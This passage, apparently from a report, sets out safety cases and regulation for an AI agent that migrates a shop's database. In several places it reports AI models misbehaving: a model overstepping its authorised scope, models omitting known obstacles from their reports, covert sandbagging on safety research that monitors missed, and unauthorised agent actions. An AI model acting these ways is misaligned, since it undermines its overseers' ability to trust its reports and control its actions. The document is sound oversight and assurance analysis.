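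The upgrade also affected oversight, because Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges. A company that relied on a monitor reading that reasoning would have to test the monitor again. OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent on difficult tasks and worse at staying within its authorised scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. GPT-6.2 followed. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

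A simple first step is to replay old requests through both models on copies of the database. *RADE* (2026) measures drift as the share of requests on which two versions produce different outcomes, such as acting, refusing or asking a person. If the models differ on 24 of 300 requests (illustrative), the drift is 8% and engineers know which 24 to read. They should also run the old model twice, because the same model can answer the same request differently. In a study of 2023 models, the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% or 7.0% of repeats. This measure doesn't count cases where both models act but delete different rows, so the shop should also compare the resulting tables.

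For each new model version, *Recursive Governance* (2026) requires operators to suspend the agent, discard the old baseline of normal behaviour, and validate the agent again before reinstating it. With two months' notice, the shop can keep the old model running during the trials and then begin a staged rollout of the new one. If the supplier changes the model without notice, suspending the agent is the only safe choice for migrations.

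### The cheapest sufficient evidence

After the register has removed the stale evidence, the shop may still have far more evidence than a particular change requires. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (Goswami, 2026) describes how to find the cheapest sufficient set. The method needs a list of obligations (the properties the change must preserve) and rules for combining evidence. A program applies the rules to a chosen set of evidence until nothing new follows, then checks whether the results include every obligation. An optimiser searches for the cheapest set that passes this check.

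For a migration that archives old orders, one obligation might be to preserve every order unaltered. Checking this requires both a row count and a comparison of values, because a count alone would miss changed totals. If checking the database's log could establish the same thing with less work, the optimiser would select that check instead.

Goswami tried the method on records that coding agents had left from earlier projects. For one Rust program, a local change needed two pieces of evidence, a successful build and tests of individual steps. A change that also affected sequences of events needed a third. Another version had failed its test of event sequences, so the method reported that no available set of evidence was sufficient. That may be the most useful result for the shop, since an engineer in a hurry might have treated the tests that passed as enough.

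The larger experiment used 249 artificial graphs. The optimiser typically took less than 20 milliseconds on the largest graphs, which had 500 pieces of evidence, but it reached the 60-second limit on some much smaller graphs with many alternative ways to establish each property. In five of the groups with a solution, the cheapest set typically left out 50% to 80% of the evidence, and in two it left out none.

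Goswami also replaced each rule of the form "these two together" with two separate links, as a simple traceability table might. The selected evidence was then insufficient in 135 of 267 tasks. Those were all the tasks in the groups built around such rules, so the figure reflects the make-up of the benchmark and does not estimate how often the error occurs in real software. If a safety case links both the row count and the value comparison to the same claim without specifying that the claim needs both, someone could easily drop the slower check.

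People supplied all the obligations and rules by hand, and Goswami did not measure whether agents work better with the selected evidence. If the shop forgets that accountants rely on a table, the method will find an efficient and valid set of evidence for an incomplete list of obligations.

### When AI writes the code, the tests and the case

Drawing up that list automatically is part of a larger problem. Britto (2026), in *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, considers what it would take for agents to do most of a company's engineering while people govern aims and risks. Britto, who works at Ericsson, finds six gaps:

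1. Deciding whether a specification is good enough for an agent to act on.
2. Choosing which evidence a particular change needs.
3. Producing that evidence as fast as agents produce changes.
4. Judging whether the evidence is credible and independent.
5. Working out which evidence survives each change.
6. Setting an agent's authority according to the current evidence, and reducing it when the evidence weakens.

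Srivastava's register addresses the fifth gap, and Goswami's method part of the second. Britto offers an architecture for closing all six but no implementation.

The fourth gap is especially awkward if the same model writes the code, the tests and the safety case. Suppose a developer asks for a migration that archives "closed" orders, and the model takes "closed" to include orders still awaiting a refund. It writes the migration, a test that confirms those orders have moved, and an entry in the safety case that cites the test. All three agree because they share the same mistake. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, calls this self-attestation and recommends checks that the agent neither wrote nor can modify. The shop's accountants could supply one by comparing the total of outstanding refunds before and after the migration.

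A model may also put less effort into this kind of work. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, and it completed about 16% of the graded items when they were described as capabilities research and about 10% when they were described as safety research. Monitors did not flag most of the sessions in which staff had first noticed the problem, and instructions to be careful widened the gap by half, according to the OpenAI report quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. A restore test differs greatly from AI safety research, so the shop's model may work normally on it. The shop can check by planting faults in a migration and counting how many the AI-written tests detect.

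Human review is slow by comparison. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They had four language models review smaller cases and found them useful as assistants, but the models sometimes invented problems or gave comments too general to act on. Today's models are much stronger and would probably do better, though they can still misread something in the same way as the safety case's author.

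As an illustration, if people and agents change the shop's software 40 times a day and checking the safety case takes 20 minutes per change, the checks take more than 13 hours a day. The register reduces this by limiting checks to changes that touch a declared dependency. If there are still too many to check, the shop should release fewer changes, because an unchecked change leaves the top claim unsupported even if the code is good.

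### Indicators and triggers

A dynamic safety case links its claims to measurements from the running system. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, calls these measurements safety performance indicators. Each has a threshold, and crossing it counts against a particular claim. Some indicators record past accidents and others give early warning. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the standard does not let a developer rely only on indicators that record past accidents. For the shop, those indicators would provide too little data anyway, because its target allows one permanent loss in 20 years.

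The number of harmful proposals that the gate blocks is a better indicator. Claim 1 allows about 1.4 harmful proposals a week. If the shop sets the threshold at six blocked in a week, an agent that just meets the claim will reach it by chance about once in six years. But the indicator is too slow to replace trials before an upgrade, because if the upgrade doubled the rate of harmful proposals, the weekly count would take about 15 weeks on average to reach six.

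Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes rules for turning such measurements into permissions. A failed check blocks the action, and so does a check that did not run. An approval lapses if the model, the rules or the inputs change before the action. If a required review misses its deadline, the action waits or stops, and never goes ahead by default. The shop could set these triggers:

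| Event | What the agent loses |
|---|---|
| It permanently destroys customer records | All write access |
| It uses a credential that nobody gave it | All access, and the shop replaces the credential |
| A restore drill fails | The migration account, until someone has explained the failure and a new drill has succeeded |
| The model changes without new trials | The migration account |
| The gate blocks six harmful proposals in a week (illustrative) | Migrations of customer records |
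| Evidence for one of the four claims expires | Migrations of customer records |

Each trigger should be sufficient on its own. In Zabolotnii's test on 174 constructed cases, a rule that combined the warning signs into a score, using example weights, let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. A threshold chosen in hindsight fixed this. But on 124 further cases, written by another company's model that had not seen the rules, even the strict version let through 35 of 79 faults because nothing measured them. A silent model update at the shop would be such a fault unless the shop replayed a fixed set of tasks every night and compared the results.

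A program outside the agent's control should withdraw the agent's access. If it disables the account halfway through a migration, the checkout may be unable to save orders, so it should let the current transaction finish or roll back, then start the separate program that restores the old table layout.

The shop can test the whole arrangement by deliberately making a harmless change, such as adding an unused permission, and timing how long the case takes to reflect it. Dykstra calls this delay invalidation latency. At four migrations a day, a one-week delay would mean 28 migrations run on evidence that no longer applied.

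### After an incident

Whatever the law requires it to report, the shop needs a record from which engineers can reconstruct and replay the event. Before anyone restores the data, it should save:

- the exact commands and their times, from the database's own log
- the versions of the model, prompt, tools, permissions and gate
- everything the agent had in its prompt, including the results of earlier steps
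- the result of each check, including any that did not run
- the name of anyone who approved the change and the information they saw
- a copy of the damaged tables
- the claims in the safety case that the incident contradicts

The agent's own explanation can go into the file, but only as one more output to check. Engineers should also replay the incident soon, because they can't once the supplier retires the model.

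Srivastava divides the response to an incident into six stages: discover, reproduce, contain, fix, verify and learn. For serious harm, different people must make and verify the fix. The last stage is complete only when the incident has led to a change in the evaluation, such as adding a test or marking old evidence as invalid. Under this rule, the shop would not be able to close an incident just by adding a sentence to the prompt.

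Near misses should be handled the same way. Suppose the agent empties the orders table and the shop restores every row within an hour. The top claim still holds because no permanent loss has occurred, but the gate has missed a harmful change. The agent should lose the migration account until engineers know why the gate missed the change, and then restart at an early stage of the rollout.

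## What regulators require and how they could judge a case

None of the main AI laws in force in December 2026 requires the shop to write a safety case. In the EU, the company that supplies the shop's model has to defend something like a safety case to a regulator, and British banks have to be able to explain their agents to their regulators. An ordinary company that lets an agent maintain its database has mostly received advice rather than binding rules.

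### The EU's AI Act and the shop's agent

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover them, though the Commission calls its thinking preliminary. When an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the agent system are regulated separately, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The model's developer is responsible for the model, while the agent's provider and its deployer (the organisation that uses it) are responsible for the system. A shop that builds its own agent is probably both provider and deployer. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* warns such companies that the model developer's compliance work does not cover their agent.

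The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties in July, to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The provider will then need technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. This partly resembles a safety case, because one of those requirements is to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But a provider could address each requirement without arguing that the whole deployment is safe.

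The shop's agent is almost certainly not high-risk. The critical infrastructure category covers only "safety components", and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, calls it a narrow gateway. Under the amended Act, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or service efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not one that manages trouble tickets or predicts network load.

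A harder case would be an agent that migrates the database a power company's control room uses to monitor the grid. The company might describe the agent as a maintenance tool, but a faulty migration could give the operators wrong readings. The classification would probably depend on whether the grid's safety functions run separately from that database. The European Commission's examples are still in draft, and its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

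A high-risk agent that enters service before the deadline is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but agents for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The amendment does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant design change. A new model should count, because it invalidates the trials and much of the other evidence.

Two duties do apply to the shop if it operates in the EU. It must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although the European Parliament and Council removed any need to guarantee a particular level. It must also protect its customer records under the GDPR, which requires security appropriate to the risk, including regular tests of the safeguards and the ability to restore personal data in good time after an incident. The shop's restore drills and nightly comparison of permissions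 would be good evidence that it can restore data and that it tests its safeguards. A data protection authority might well be the first regulator to read part of its safety case.

### What model developers have to show

The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before they place it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer has to demonstrate in that report why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, according to Kennedys' *Transparency,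 copyright, security*.

That is the closest thing to a safety case in EU AI law, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). But the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers models, not the systems other companies build on them, so a developer could satisfy the AI Office without considering how often its model deletes the wrong database table.

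Two American states have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires the state to approve a model before its release or covers a company that only pays to use another developer's model.

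Britain has no equivalent law. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let its AI Security Institute test new models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation might eventually follow, but the government had not committed to it by early August, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

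eWeek notes that any such law would have to specify whether the tests cover only the model or the whole agent, with its tools, credentials and network access. In the institute's own cyber tests that July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. Those agents had internet access and their usual cyber safeguards were off, so the same models might behave differently under other conditions. A compulsory test of each new model would give the shop better information about its supplier, but it would not detect a forgotten administrator's password in the shop's own configuration files.

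### Rules for financial firms

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) comes closer to asking for an argument about a particular deployment. Its page *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026, sets out expectations for financial firms and technology providers. Above all, firms must demonstrate that they understand their systems, how autonomous those systems are, the risks they create and the controls needed "in real time and in stress situations" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*). The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the agent.

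The page interprets existing law and does not add to it. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) makes the same point about the guidance the FCA published in October. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the regulator's chief executive told a parliamentary committee in the same month that it was not seeking new powers over AI. But existing law lets the FCA fine firms, ban individuals and prosecute, so a bank can hardly treat the page as optional.

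The FCA also expects assurance of agents to be continuous and conditional, and wants firms to report significant AI failures and near misses, as The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports. If a bank's agent emptied a payments table and engineers restored it within an hour, the bank might therefore have to report the event, whereas the online shop would only have to investigate a similar one.

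Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU to record, test, assess, approve and verify every change to their computer systems in a controlled way. The detailed rules require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request it and carry it out. A bank's database agent could therefore propose and run a migration, but not approve it. It is much less clear whether a second model could count as independent, especially if it shares the agent's training and reads the agent's reasons for the change. The bank would have to defend its answer to its financial supervisor.

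### Advice for everyone else

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published in May 2026, is not binding. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. The shop's cart clean-up probably does not, since a nightly script used to do it. An agent is more useful for migrations, which need more judgement, but migrations are also the tasks the agencies would be most likely to exclude.

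The guidance has separate recommendations for developers, vendors and operators, including that operators define in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. Such advice may still gain some legal force, because a court or an insurer could use it to decide whether a company took reasonable care.

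The shop's position could change if its business did:

| Rule or advice | Status in December 2026 | What would bring the shop's agent within it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | The agent takes on a listed use, such as ranking job applicants, or a safety role in infrastructure or a regulated product |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Law, with fines possible since August 2026 | The shop develops such a model itself |
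| GDPR | Law | Nothing more, if the shop serves customers in the EU |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | In force in California, due in New York in January 2027 | The shop becomes a large developer of frontier models |
| DORA | Law since January 2025 | The shop becomes a financial firm in the EU |
| FCA page on agents | Expectations under existing law | The shop takes up a regulated activity in Britain, such as arranging credit |
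| Guidance from the five countries' agencies and from Singapore | Voluntary | Nothing more, since both address companies that use agents |
| British tests before release | Voluntary, for model developers | A new law that covers whole agents as well as models |

### Three ways to regulate production agents

A government that wanted to do more could prescribe particular controls, require a regulator to approve a safety case before the agent starts work, or leave companies free to act and make them pay for the harm they cause.

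Approval in advance works for nuclear sites and offshore platforms partly because there are few of them. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four months of one person's time. Suppose a regulator needed a tenth of that, or eight working days, to review a database agent, and 10,000 companies each had one (both figures are illustrative). The first round would take 80,000 working days, or a year's work for about 360 reviewers. If each company changed its model twice a year and needed approval each time, the regulator would permanently need twice as many reviewers. If a supplier retired a model at two months' notice, companies using it would also have little time to wait for approval of a replacement.

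Prescribed controls are much easier to inspect. An auditor could check in an hour or so whether an agent's credentials can delete the backups, and a ban on such credentials would have addressed a central failure at both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. But a company can satisfy every rule and still have a gap that no rule covers. Rules also become outdated. A requirement for human approval of every command might have seemed prudent in 2024, but people tend to approve such prompts without scrutiny.

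Enforcing liability doesn't require inspectors, because courts consider only cases where somebody claims to have been harmed. But many victims will never sue. If 50,000 customers each lost the record of a $20 guarantee, the total loss would be $1 million, but no single customer would have a reason to hire a lawyer. A small company may also be unable to pay damages. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers destroyed data. However, only individuals can claim under it, and not for data used professionally, so the shop could not use it to make its supplier pay for a lost orders table. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

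All three designs need experts, but the level of expertise differs. An ordinary database engineer can check a permission, while judging whether a gate and a backup system might fail together takes someone who understands both. Regulators are already short of people for simpler work. According to National Law Review's *Agentic AI*, the FCA is building AI tools to help it oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms that enter its remit in 2028. The Digital Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office appoint outside experts and creates a category of official testing bodies that includes agentic AI, but those bodies will still need qualified staff. Approval by reviewers who do not understand the system could do harm, because it would give the company an official reason to stop looking for problems.

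Commercial secrecy is a smaller obstacle than companies may suggest, because a regulator can read the parts of a safety case that should stay private, such as the gate's exact rules, in confidence. AISI planned in 2024 to let several parties inspect sensitive cases and to publish only the parts that others could reuse. Liability is a more awkward problem. If the shop writes down that its gate and restores have never been tested together, and then loses its customers' records, that sentence may become evidence against it, so its lawyers might prefer a vaguer safety case. A regulator could reduce this effect by treating an honestly recorded gap more leniently than one the company should have found but didn't.

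Split responsibility is a harder problem. The PocketOS deletion involved four companies: PocketOS, the maker of the coding tool, the developer of the model and the hosting provider. If approval were required in advance, one of them, probably the operator, would have to defend the whole deployment, although it controls the least. In a lawsuit, each could blame the others. The EU has also divided supervision. The AI Office alone supervises agents whose developer also made the model, while a national authority would normally supervise an agent built on another company's model.

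A mixture of these approaches would probably work best. Regulators could prescribe a few controls, such as backups beyond the agent's reach, for every agent that can change production data. Companies whose agents can do serious damage could keep a safety case and show it on request, which is close to what the FCA expects of banks. Only systems such as grid control, where one failure could hurt many people, would need approval in advance, and liability would apply to everyone. The weak point is that regulators may rarely read the safety cases companies keep. If a regulator reads 2% of them a year at random, each company can expect a review once in 50 years. The regulator would have to prioritize the cases for the riskiest deployments and read the relevant case after every serious incident, or most companies would have little reason to write good ones.

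### Using a supplier's case as a premise

The shop's safety case depends on facts that only its suppliers know. A supplier could publish its own safety case, and the shop could use the conclusions as premises. For example, the model's developer might conclude that a certain version reports refused commands in at least 99% of cases. The shop could then cite that claim, provided it uses the same version in similar conditions.

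The wording has to match, so a finding about catastrophes will not do. The shop can also check some premises much better than others:

| Premise | Who could supply it | What the shop can check | What the shop has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no hidden aim to destroy records | Model developer | Very little | The developer's training, audits and unpublished results |
| The model behind this name has not changed | Model developer | Answers to a fixed set of tasks, every night | That no change was too subtle for those tasks |
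| The software around the model never drops a standing instruction | Tool vendor | Full prompts from its own sessions, if the vendor records them | That the next release will behave the same way |
| Nobody can delete the backups with the agent's credentials | Cloud provider | Deletion attempts from the agent's account | The provider's internal systems and older interfaces |

Outside reviewers may also see more than the shop ever will, as METR did when it read Anthropic's internal report.

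Doubts about the premises also add up. If the shop is 95% confident in each of the four premises in the table, its confidence that all four are true should be at least 80% (1 − 4 × 0.05), but it can't be more precise unless it knows how the doubts are related. A false premise would affect every other customer of the same supplier at once. The FCA expects firms to understand such concentration, including reliance on a single model. Regulators therefore have good reason to begin with the suppliers, since one careful review of a widely used model could strengthen thousands of operators' cases.

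The amended AI Act contains a useful model for the contract between a supplier and an operator. If a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over adequate technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply its model and tools, covering the information and technical help they will give.

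The shop's agent is not high-risk, so the shop has to negotiate for the same information. As a small customer it has little bargaining power, but it should at least ask for advance notice of every model change. If the supplier refuses, the safety case should record the lack of notice as a gap and rely on the nightly test tasks.

### What a reviewer would ask to see

The reviewer might be a regulator, an insurer or an engineer from another team. Whoever it is should look at the systems as well as the document, and should choose the samples, because the shop would naturally pick its best ones. For the shop's agent, a competent reviewer would ask for:

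1. The reason for using an agent, and why a script could not do each task.
2. The agent's permissions, read from the live database during the visit, and a search of its machine for other credentials.
3. An attempt to delete a backup and alter a log from the agent's own account.
4. A restore of a table that the reviewer picks, carried out by the person who would be on call at night.
5. The full history of one recent migration, including the developer's request, the information the approver saw, the database's log and any resulting change to the safety case.
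6. Every failed drill and repeated test, including those the shop blamed on something else.
7. A list of the times anyone switched off the gate, with names and durations.
8. The tests in which harmful changes had to get past both the gate and the restores.
9. The version and date behind each claim from a supplier.
10. The names of those who tried to prove the agent unsafe, and what they stood to gain by succeeding.
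11. The events that would make the shop withdraw the agent's access, and the last time it practised doing so.

The tenth request follows from AISI's point that failed attacks count as evidence of safety only if the attackers were capable and had a good incentive to succeed. A friendly colleague who spends an afternoon attacking the system may meet neither condition.

The reviewer should read the answers to the second, third and fourth requests first, because they take little time to review and can decide the case. For example, if the agent's account can delete the backups, the reviewer doesn't need to read 300 trial migrations.

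Samples of past work have limits too. If the reviewer traces 20 of the year's 1,460 migrations and finds nothing wrong, up to 14% of the year's migrations could still contain a fault, at the 95% confidence level. Such a sample can reveal careless habits but not rare disasters, so the reviewer should spend most of their time on the reasoning about how the safeguards could fail together.

The reviewer can also accept only part of the case. The shop could probably justify cart clean-up straight away. For migrations of customer records, a sensible reviewer would first ask for the missing joint tests. Until the shop has done them, the reviewer would let the agent write the migrations but have a person run them.
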